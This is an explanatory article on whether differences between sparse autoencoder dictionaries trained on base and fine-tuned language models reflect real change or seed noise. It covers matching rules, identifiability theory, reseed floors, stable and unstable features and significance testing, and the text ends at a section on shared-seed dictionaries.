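# Comparing Sparse Autoencoder Dictionaries Before and After Fine-Tuning: Real Change or Training Noise

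## What a dictionary comparison measures and why it can mislead

Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a neural network to find out what training changed. Usually, one version is a base model, trained on a large and general body of text, and the other is a fine-tuned model, which starts from the base model's weights and trains further on something narrower, such as conversations or computer code. Researchers want to know whether the further training gave the model new internal features or only changed how it uses old ones. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers can train an SAE on each model and check which directions appear in both lists. But two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model also learn different lists, so a difference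 between lists does not by itself show that fine-tuning changed anything.

### Activations, features and decoder directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers. In Pythia-160M, a small open model popular in this field, the vector has 768 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys one explanation, called superposition, in which the network represents more properties of the text than the vector has dimensions, so the directions that stand for those properties have to overlap. It may still be possible to separate the properties if only a few are present at any one token.

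An SAE tries to do this in two steps. Its encoder computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

and its decoder computes

x̂ = Dz + c.

Here x is the activation, E and D are matrices, b and c are offset vectors, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The vector z is much longer than x. For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives z 4,096 entries for the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M and lets 40 be non-zero at a time. The reconstruction x̂ is then an offset plus a weighted sum of 40 columns of D.

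The dictionary is the full list of columns. A feature is one column together with the inputs on which the feature fires, meaning those for which its entry in z is non-zero. The column is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The encoder determines when a feature fires. Two features can fire on the same inputs but have different decoder directions, or the reverse.

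Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Minimizing this error alone would not produce sparse codes, so training also has to limit the number of active features. The older method adds a penalty. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z), where S is typically the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of z, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An SAE could lower this penalty without making z sparser by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D to compensate, so the standard recipe holds every column at length one. TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries of z for each input, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n inputs, so a complicated token may use more than k features and a simple one fewer.

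### The simplest diff and its pairing rules

The most direct way to compare two models is to train one SAE on each, pair up the features of the two dictionaries, and call the unpaired features "lost" if they are in the base model's dictionary or "new" if they are in the other. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, used this method to count the features that did and did not survive pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. The same method applies to fine-tuning. In both cases, drawing conclusions about the models from their dictionaries assumes that training an SAE twice on an unchanged model would produce the same dictionary.

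To decide whether two features are the same, most studies compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. The loosest rule matches each feature in dictionary A to the feature in dictionary B with the highest cosine, provided that cosine reaches a chosen threshold. Several features in A can therefore match the same feature in B. The mutual-nearest-neighbour rule also requires each feature to be the other's best match. One-to-one matching gives every feature a different partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total cosine, though some features may not be paired with their closest match.

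These rules can disagree even on simple data. Suppose that A contains two directions in a plane, at 0 and 30 degrees, that B contains two at 10 and 90 degrees, and that the threshold is 0.7. By best cosine, both features of A match B's feature at 10 degrees (0.985 and 0.940), so nothing is lost. B's feature at 90 degrees has a best cosine of only 0.5, so it counts as new. The mutual rule and the Hungarian algorithm also leave A's feature at 30 degrees unmatched, giving one lost feature and one new one. On real dictionaries the difference between the rules may be small. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbour.

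The result also depends on the cosine threshold for counting two directions as the same feature. The directions (1,1)/√2 and (1,0) are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.707, so they count as the same feature at a threshold of 0.7 but as different features at 0.75, where a diff would report a loss and a gain. Borobia and colleagues give results at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and treat 0.7 as the main one. Paulo and Belrose also use 0.7 but are stricter, since they require the encoder and decoder vectors to match the same partner and to pass the threshold separately.

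In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and the best of several thousand random candidates stays well under 0.2, so a match at 0.7 is not due to chance. But a cosine of 0.7 still leaves about half of one direction's squared length outside the other. Nelson and colleagues regard an average cosine of 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of more than 45 degrees, as essentially no agreement. The exact cut-off would matter little if cosines fell into two well-separated groups, and Paulo and Belrose did find two modes on Pythia-160M. A study using another model and SAE has to check whether that holds, most simply by reporting the whole distribution.

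Some studies avoid the threshold by reporting an average. Song and colleagues, for example, report the mean absolute cosine over the best one-to-one matching. This mean is not directly comparable to a match rate, which is the share of features that find a sufficiently similar partner. If every pair has a cosine of 0.8, the mean is 0.8 and the match rate at a threshold of 0.7 is 100%. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1.0 and half have 0.6, the mean is still 0.8, but the match rate is 50%.

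All of these rules compare weights. Another approach runs the same text through both SAEs and pairs features whose activations rise and fall together. This adds information because, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out, decoder cosine does not show whether two features are active on the same tokens. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) matched features between successive checkpoints of a single SAE training run on Pythia-160M. The decoder cosines stayed between 0.984 and 1.000 from the random start to the end of training, but when features were matched by their firing patterns, similarity started at 0.13 and rose to 1.0. Independently trained SAEs would not show such uniformly high cosines, since successive checkpoints inherit their directions from one another. Still, the example shows that features can have nearly identical decoder directions and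 fire on different tokens.

An even stricter test is whether removing either of two matched features has the same effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting the share of pairs that pass such a test alongside the share with a high decoder cosine similarity.

### Reordering and real non-uniqueness

Two dictionaries can look different just because their features are listed in a different order, which is arbitrary in an SAE. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a "shuffled" SAE, made by permuting the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder to match. It computes the same function with the same features, but its weights would have little in common with the original's if compared entry by entry. Any of the pairing rules above undoes the shuffle. Differences in scale don't matter either, and fixing the length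 of the columns removes them.

Two dictionaries can contain different features and still describe the data equally well. Shi and colleagues give a two-dimensional example from Chanin and colleagues. One property of the text has direction (1,0) and a second has direction (0,1), and the second occurs only when the first does. The activation is therefore always (0,0), (1,0) or (1,1). A dictionary with the directions (1,0) and (0,1) reconstructs all three exactly. A dictionary with the directions (1,0) and (1,1) does too, provided its encoder keeps the first feature inactive whenever the second is active.

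Sparsity favours the merged dictionary. To produce (1,1), the separate dictionary needs two active features, with an L1 penalty of 2, while the merged one needs a single feature, with a penalty of √2 once its column has length one. Under TopK with k = 1, only the merged dictionary can reconstruct everything, but with k = 2 both can. Suppose that two SAE runs on the same model produce different dictionaries, one separate and one merged. The direction (1,0) has an exact match, and (0,1) pairs with (1,1)/√2 at a cosine of 0.707. With a matching threshold of 0.75, that second pair doesn't count as a match, so the comparison shows one lost feature and one new feature even though the model is the same.

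The construction is artificial, and Shi and colleagues caution that it does not prove that the best possible dictionary merges features in this way. But it shows that low reconstruction error is not enough to identify the right dictionary. Nelson and colleagues go further and prove that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs with identical decoder directions but different encoders can achieve the same reconstruction accuracy and still activate different features on the same inputs.

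### When theory guarantees a unique dictionary

Mathematicians studied this problem as dictionary learning long before SAEs, and they found conditions under which the solution is unique. Nelson and colleagues adapt this idea of uniqueness to SAEs, calling an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to the order and sign of the features. Because the definition doesn't depend on the model's "true" features, one can check stability without knowing them, but stable features might still be the wrong ones.

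The basic condition for sparse codes to be unique uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) states the standard result that if the spark exceeds 2m, no vector has two different codes with at most m active features. If two such codes gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2m directions that sums to zero, which is impossible when the spark exceeds 2m. In the plane, for example, the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2 have a spark of 3. Codes with one active feature are therefore unique, but codes with up to two are not, since (1,1) is both the sum of the first two directions and a multiple of the third.

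Computing the spark is NP-hard, so nobody can check it for a dictionary of realistic size. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, is easy to compute and gives a sufficient condition for codes to be unique. If the coherence is μ, any linearly dependent set must contain at least 1 + 1/μ directions, so codes with m active features are unique whenever μ(2m − 1) < 1. For 40 active features, μ would have to be below 0.013. But a geometric limit known as the Welch bound puts the coherence of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions at 0.032 or more, so this condition can never guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active features in a dictionary of that shape.

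This is a limit on the certificate, and Shi and colleagues note that other properties can certify more. The best known is restricted isometry, which requires that ‖Dz‖² stay close to ‖z‖² for every sparse z. Checking it means going through every combination of features, which is again impossible. Nelson and colleagues therefore relax the condition to combinations that occur in the data. They prove that if two SAEs meet the relaxed condition and reconstruct well, and there is enough variety in which features occur together, the SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes. The toy case above lacks this variety because its second property never appears without the first.

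For the dictionary itself, Song and colleagues adapt a classical theorem showing that two dictionaries agree up to order and scale if both satisfy the spark condition and both exactly reproduce a suitable set of sparse examples. They argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards these conditions, but it is hard to tell how close it gets. The number of examples in the theorem is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary, which is more than 10¹⁹⁰ for 40 features out of 4,096. A smaller set may well suffice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens, and their ordinary TopK SAE did not reconstruct its inputs exactly, leaving a mean squared error of 0.166 on Pythia-160M activations scaled to length one.

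Nelson and colleagues name three further obstacles. Most SAEs allow only positive activations, so a dictionary often contains a direction and nearly its opposite, which pushes coherence towards its maximum. Nobody knows in general whether trained dictionaries are well enough conditioned for codes to be unique. The encoder, a single matrix followed by a cut-off, may be too simple to find the right code even when the dictionary is perfect. They built an SAE that addresses all three. On their simplest synthetic data, its runs agreed almost perfectly, with a mean matched cosine of 0.999, but on Pythia-160M the mean was 0.797, slightly below the 0.813 of plain TopK. They attribute the remaining disagreement to optimization.

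Theorems about SAEs also rely on assumptions about the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires few features per input and nearly orthogonal directions, and warns that isolating individual features is otherwise much harder or impossible. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that recent recovery results depend on specific properties of the data, such as extreme sparsity.

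Dictionary size can also make a comparison misleading. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 features on it. The learned dictionaries matched the true features with a mean cosine of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. When a dictionary has more features than it needs, several learned directions can represent one true feature about equally well, and different runs settle on different ones. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since the comparison with the true features counts only the best 80 of the 160 learned features and the comparison between runs counts all of them. Still, nobody can choose the dictionary size that would avoid the problem, because nobody knows how many features a real language model has.

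### What can make two dictionaries differ

The model is thus one of several things that can differ between two dictionaries. The random seed sets the SAE's initial weights, and because the loss has many local optima, training from different weights can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that two large SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Width and sparsity also affect the overlap between seeds, which fell in their experiments with wider dictionaries and larger values of k. Longer training raised the overlap, so two SAEs that stop early may differ only because neither has finished training.

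Then there is the text on which the SAE trains. It is natural to train the base model's SAE on general text and the fine-tuned model's SAE on conversations, but then the data and the model change together. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) treats the training set as a variable in its own right and uses Hungarian matching with a threshold to compare the resulting dictionaries. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried to separate the two influences by retraining one dictionary on new data and on a new model in different orders. As a control they put an ordinary pretrained model in the place of the fine-tuned one. Many features still rotated and fired on the new text. They present the work as preliminary, but the lesson for the simplest diff is plain enough: both SAEs should see activations from the same text. (A crosscoder, a single dictionary with one decoder direction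 per model for each feature, does without the pairing step and has difficulties of its own.)

A real change from fine-tuning could take at least two forms. Fine-tuning might create a direction that the base model did not use, which is what most people mean by a new feature. It might also leave the directions alone and use them on different inputs or more often. Decoder cosines miss this second kind of change because they compare only the directions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) offers a possible example. Throughout fine-tuning on four tasks, the raw activations kept a cosine above 0.960 with those of the original model, but the codes that a fixed, pretrained SAE assigned to the same activations drifted much further, to a cosine as low as 0.557. Because the dictionary was the same before and after, all of that drift is in which features fired and how strongly.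 It is less clear how much of the drift matters to the model, since a small shift in an activation can push a feature across the firing threshold and change the code abruptly.

A feature's direction may also rotate. Most researchers would say that a feature survived a 10-degree rotation but not an 80-degree one, but there is no mathematically determined cutoff between them. Bricken and colleagues raise the more awkward possibility that the entire representation rotates during fine-tuning, a drift that reflects no important difference. For example, if a plane rotates by 45 degrees, (1,0) becomes (1,1)/√2 and (0,1) becomes (−1,1)/√2. The angles between features stay the same, and if the network's later layers rotated with them, it would compute the same outputs as before. But a diff with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.75 would count every original feature as lost, because each one's similarity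 to its rotated version is only about 0.71.

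## How much two dictionaries of the same model differ

Training a second dictionary on the same model, changing only the random seed, measures training noise directly. The match rate between the two dictionaries is the reseed floor. The match rate between dictionaries from a base model and its fine-tuned version is evidence that the model changed only if it falls clearly below that floor.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth feedforward network in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the initial weights differed. Under their strict matching rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B came from larger dictionaries, with 131,072 features.

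They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia with new seeds. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of finding a partner in each new SAE, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would have had no partner in any of the eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, and a large group almost never reappears when the seed changes.

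Many of these orphan features are still easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature fires. One orphan feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, against an average of 0.72. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on something unrelated. Features found in more seeds scored higher on average, but a clear explanation does not guarantee that a feature will reappear.

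### The chance that a feature reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured reproducibility feature by feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small open model with 768-dimensional activations, at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time, and trained on a billion tokens in the same order as the others. Taking one SAE as the anchor, they estimated the reappearance probability of its feature i as

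p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95,

where Xᵢ is the number of other SAEs with at least one decoder direction at a cosine of 0.7 or more to feature i. One-to-one matching picked almost the same set of matched features.

The mean of p̂ over all features was about 0.75. This is also the expected match rate between two of these SAEs, because it averages each feature's chance of having a match. The reseed floor in this setting is therefore about 75%, and a simple diff would count about 4,100 of the 16,384 features as lost even though GPT-2 had not changed.

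Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their comparison of SAE types, 52.2% of the features in this setting were stable and 9.8% were unstable. Another of their tables gives 44.7% and 8.0% for the same layer and width, so these shares are uncertain by several percentage points. The remaining 38% or so fall between the two thresholds. Their mean p̂ must be about 0.6 to give the overall mean of 0.75, though many of them are just below 0.95.

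### What stable and unstable features contribute

To find out how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen features from each group and measured the drop in explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. They also replaced the original activation in GPT-2 with the damaged reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. Because unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one.

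Even with this handicap, removing unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the prediction loss only modestly. Removing a much smaller number of stable features did much more harm. Features that reappear under a new seed therefore account for most of what the SAE reconstructs and most of what GPT-2's predictions depend on in that reconstruction. But these results are averages over ordinary text. A feature that fires on one token in 550 could matter a great deal on those tokens and barely change the average, and a narrow fine-tuning run may well affect such features.

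Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatic explanations of unstable features tend to describe spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while those of stable features more often describe constructions, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 88 out of 100 features into the right group.

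Other work also links stability to frequency. Song and colleagues sorted the matched features of two Pythia-160M SAEs by how often they fired and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.514 for the rarest group and 0.964 for the most frequent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also describes frequent and semantically clear features as more stable. But frequency is a poor substitute for rebuilding the dictionary to check whether a feature recurs, because Paulo and Belrose found many orphans that fired more often than features shared by all nine of their SAEs.

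### Why a feature can fail to reappear

An unstable feature might reflect nothing in the model, or it might be one of several ways to describe something that every SAE finds. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane span it, so two SAEs can cover the same plane without sharing any directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in their GPT-2 dictionaries. They computed the effective rank of each group of decoder directions, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those that the directions hardly use. The unstable features occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and an equally large sample of stable features occupied about 620. They then found the subspace that best fits the unstable features of one SAE, and it captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable features as of the first's. The unstable features of different seeds thus lie in much the same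 subspace, although it has about 450 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane.

One experiment tested whether a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable, using synthetic 32-dimensional data built from 100 known features. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. Across SAEs trained with different seeds, the 80 generic features reappeared almost every time and lined up with the true directions. The 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly. However, the subspaces spanned by the learned features that stood in for them overlapped across seeds more than those of random features would.

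The plane is difficult because the spark condition guarantees unique codes there only if at most one of its features is active, and in this data an average of 1.6 of the 20 are active at once.

Rotation within the plane can't be the full explanation, though. At the usual threshold of 0.7, a direction matches anything within about 46 degrees on either side, or a quarter of the circle. If each SAE had 20 directions at random angles in the plane, a given feature would match none of another SAE's directions only about 0.3% of the time. So the SAEs must have had fewer directions in the plane, or directions with components outside it.

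Some information about the 20 features survived. When exactly one unstable feature is active, adding the reconstruction error to its direction gives roughly the true direction it stands in for. Clustering these corrected vectors partly recovered the 20 originals. The method requires knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a real model, and Gerasimov and colleagues present it as a diagnostic. They regard the subspace explanation as one demonstrated mechanism that may not account for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

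Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest a different mechanism. They noticed that an SAE's loss levels off early in training, while its decoder directions are still close to their random starting values. To test how well an SAE can perform when its directions barely move, they trained some on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and forced every decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These SAEs explained only about 6% less variance than ordinary ones and were just as easy to interpret. If ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting points, then much of each dictionary's content comes from its own random seed. This can't be true of most features in the GPT-2 experiment, where about half reappeared in at least 95% of runs from unrelated starting values. It is more plausible for rare features, which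 get few training updates, and for very wide dictionaries, such as the 73,728-feature ones that Korznikov and colleagues trained.

### Comparison with a randomly initialized transformer

Two dictionaries might agree for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. The SAEs are trained on activations from the same text, and even an untrained transformer's activations carry information about the current token. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones, across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Seed stability therefore depends on structure that GPT-2 acquired in training, not just on the text and architecture.

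Automatic explanation scores were much worse at distinguishing the two networks, since features from the random network could also score highly. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar on a trained model, where SAEs with some weights fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A convincing explanation of a "new" feature is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning created it. Reappearance under new seeds is stronger evidence that the feature reflects the model. However, the random baseline validates that measure for a dictionary as a whole and does not show that the trained model uses any particular stable feature.

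### Why no single figure transfers

When an SAE is retrained with a different seed, the share of features with a match in the other dictionary ranges from 30% to over 90% in published results. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found most of that range within one setup in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings from a Gemini model, which turns a whole text into a single vector, and retrained three of them with another seed. The share of features with a match was 91.8% at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768.

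As the SAEs got wider, the share of matched features fell, but their number rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues expect this pattern if models build their representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove, under assumptions about the data, that a dictionary of size m recovers every atomic feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the features beyond the m most common. A larger m lowers that combined frequency, so more features meet the condition, but what happens to the rest can still depend on the seed. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it doesn't predict what share of features should match.

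The SAEs in this comparison differed in more than width. The widest kept 64 features active per text, while the other two kept 32. All three trained for the same number of steps, so the average feature fired on about 128 million training examples at the smallest width but only about 4 million at the largest. Some of the drop from 91.8% to 54.5% may come from less training per feature.

At the other extreme, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a dictionary with only 15 features to sort the sentences that a reasoning model writes into types such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the activations over each sentence, retrained the SAE with five seeds and applied the 0.7 threshold to one-to-one matches. On average, 93.3% of the features (14 of 15) matched, with a mean cosine of 0.886. They attribute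 the difference from the 30% on Llama to their dictionary's small size, which seems right. If so, their result is not evidence that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features would be as consistent across seeds.

| Study | Source of the activations | Dictionary width | Matching rule (threshold 0.7) | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 7B reasoning model, sentence averages | 15 | One-to-one | 93.3% |
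| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | One-to-one | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | One-to-one | 87.0% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | Best cosine | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | One-to-one | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth feedforward network | 32,768 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
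| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward network | 131,072 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |

The decline with width in the table may not be due to width alone, because every study also used a different model and amount of training. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the width on the same model, the effect depended on the layer. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the unstable share at layer 4 of GPT-2 from 21.9% to 8.8%, but raised it slightly at layer 10, from 3.1% to 4.0%. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%.

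The effect of model size is just as hard to isolate. Paulo and Belrose report that smaller models tend to have more shared features, but their Llama SAEs also had far more features than the others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared three models at equal dictionary widths and found that the largest, Gemma-2 2B, was the most stable. At layer 18 and a width of 16,384, only 0.5% of its features were unstable.

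The shares of stable and unstable features also depend on the sparsity rule. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had about 62 active features per token, and 81.0% of their features were stable and 0.3% unstable. With TopK and 64 active features, 52.2% were stable and 9.8% unstable, but reconstruction was better, with an explained variance of 0.892 against 0.833. BatchTopK's results were almost identical to TopK's. JumpReLU, in which each feature learns its own firing threshold, had 58 active features and an explained variance of 0.884, close to TopK's, with 3.4% of features unstable. Raising k from 32 to 80 in TopK improved reconstruction but more than doubled the unstable share, from 5.3% to 11.8%.

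Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK. But Song and colleagues found the opposite, with TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of the seven SAE types they compared on Pythia-160M. The metric may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues average the cosine over all features, and many features in their L1 dictionaries almost never fired, which lowered the average. They also tuned each SAE type's settings for the highest consistency, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared types at similar levels of sparsity. Claims that one SAE type is more stable than another should therefore come with the metric and settings used.

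Longer training raises the overlap only up to a point. On GPT-2, the unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. A reseed floor from one study therefore can't serve as the baseline for another. Researchers have to measure the floor on their own model and layer, with the same SAE settings, training budget and matching rule as the comparison they want to interpret.

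### Whether consistency should be a requirement

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully decomposes the activations but does not necessarily list the features that the model truly uses. On this view, there is no reason to expect different runs to find the same features.

Song and colleagues think it is too early to give up on consistency, and they want researchers to report it as a standard part of evaluating an SAE. They propose measuring it with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the mean absolute cosine over the best one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 8 of Pythia-160M reached 0.80. This is closer to Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it looks, because PW-MCC measures average similarity while the 42% is a match rate, and because Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. About 17% of their pairs still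 had a cosine below 0.58.

High scores on this metric correspond to similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of two matched features were. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and the pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.71.

Song and colleagues argue mainly that features that change from run to run limit what other researchers can do with the results. Nobody can replicate a finding about such a feature, and each new SAE's dictionary has to be labelled from scratch. Researchers who remove or amplify a feature to change a model's behaviour also assume that the feature is well defined. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement on real data is unlikely and that a single run is good enough for exploration, but they ask for measurements of stability when a claim is meant to support a conclusion about safety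 or causes.

The strength of this argument depends on how the dictionary is used. The pragmatic view is adequate for someone who steers a model with a single feature, because they can test directly whether it works, and it doesn't matter much whether another seed would have found it. But someone who compares two separately trained dictionaries treats a missing feature as a finding, which is justified only if the feature would have reappeared had the model not changed. They need the consistency that Song and colleagues ask for, even if they have no opinion about whether true features exist.

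Consistency can't be the only standard, however. Two SAEs whose decoders stay fixed at the same random directions would have a PW-MCC of 1 without having learned any directions. Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with frozen weights suggest that such SAEs would still do fairly well on the usual benchmarks. Stable dictionaries therefore also need to reconstruct activations well and be checked against random baselines.

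Gerasimov and colleagues show that combining several training runs can make an SAE's features more stable with little loss in reconstruction. They pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as a standard SAE and had fewer unstable features. It did slightly better than the standard SAE on two of four benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two.

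### What an unstable feature implies about the model

Suppose a feature of the base model has no match in the fine-tuned model's dictionary. If fine-tuning removed the feature, the match is certain to be missing, leaving aside chance matches. If fine-tuning did not change the feature, the match is still missing with probability 1 − p, where p is the feature's reappearance probability. A missing match therefore favours removal by a factor of 1/(1 − p). This factor is 20 for a feature with p = 0.95, but only 1.05 for one with p = 0.05, which is practically no evidence.

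The same reasoning applies to features that seem to be new. A feature missing from most rebuilds of the fine-tuned model's dictionary would usually look new even next to another dictionary of the same model. Its stability has to be estimated from rebuilds on the fine-tuned model, since rebuilds on the base model can't be used to estimate it.

A model may contain the information that an unstable feature represents even if another SAE has no matching feature. The other SAE may represent it with different directions in the same subspace or leave it out for lack of room. When Gerasimov and colleagues continued training the SAE that they had built from reproducible features, some of those features drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction and are not simply noise. However, instability does rule out treating the individual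 direction as a fixed part of the model, whose disappearance would need an explanation.

A feature that recurs across seeds is more likely to reflect the model, but it can still be a product of the training method. If sparsity favours merging two properties into one direction, every seed may merge them. Features from different seeds can also match closely in direction without having the same effect on the network. In three tests on vision models, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* found that only 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs had interchangeable effects when removed.

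Restricting a diff to stable features reduces the noise but does not eliminate it. In the GPT-2 setting, about 8,550 features count as stable, and each may still be absent from up to 5% of rebuilt dictionaries. As many as 430 of them could therefore appear lost in a single comparison even if the model had not changed.

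## Measuring an intervention against a rebuild

To measure how much fine-tuning changed a dictionary, researchers can train several SAEs on the base model and several on the fine-tuned model, all with different seeds. The effect of fine-tuning is then

effect = same-model match rate − cross-model match rate.

The same-model rate is the reseed floor. Changing the seed lowers both rates, so the subtraction removes most of its influence.

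Suppose 27% of the base model's features have a match in the fine-tuned model's dictionary, and 30% have a match in a second SAE trained on the base model with a different seed. The comparison with the fine-tuned model leaves 73% of features unmatched, but changing the seed alone leaves 70% unmatched, so the excess is 3 points.

An excess of 3 points means that fine-tuning changed 10% of the features, not 3%, if it was equally likely to change features that would have matched after a reseed and features that would not. Only 30% would have matched without fine-tuning, and only those could lose a match, so the excess is 3 out of every 30. If fine-tuning mostly changed features with a low reappearance probability, the true share could be much higher, and the match rate would barely fall.

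The floor should also come from both models. If the fine-tuned model's SAEs match each other at only 24%, the two same-model rates average 27%, the same as the cross-model rate. The 3-point gap may then only mean that the fine-tuned model's dictionaries are harder to reproduce.

Whether 3 points exceeds the noise depends on how much the match rate varies between pairs of seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives a rule for a similar problem, comparing two benchmark scores that each come from a single run. The smallest reliable difference at the 95% level is t × s × √2, where s is the standard deviation over repeated runs and t depends on the number of repeats. With five repeats, this is about 3.9s. For one same-model pair and one cross-model pair, a 3-point excess would pass this test if s were 0.5 points but not if it were 1 point.

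The rule assumes independent measurements, but match rates usually aren't independent. Three SAEs form three pairs, but each SAE belongs to two of them, so one unusual SAE shifts two of the three rates. Another dependence arises when researchers score every pair of SAEs on the same documents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* by resampling the documents and recomputing a distance for all pairs together. Their method treats the trained SAEs as fixed, so researchers have to estimate the variation between seeds separately, for example by leaving out one SAE at a time.

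A permutation test accounts for the shared SAEs. If the two models were the same, the labels "base" and "fine-tuned" would be arbitrary, so researchers can shuffle them and count how often a random split gives an excess at least as large as the real one. With three SAEs per model, there are only 10 ways to split the six into two groups of three, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however large the effect. With four per model, there are 35 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

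### Dictionaries that share a seed

Researchers can also give both SAEs the same seed, so that they start from identical weights and receive the same tokens in the same order. The match rate between two SAEs trained this way on an unchanged model is the ceiling. If the software and hardware are fully deterministic, the two SAEs should be identical and the ceiling should be 100%.

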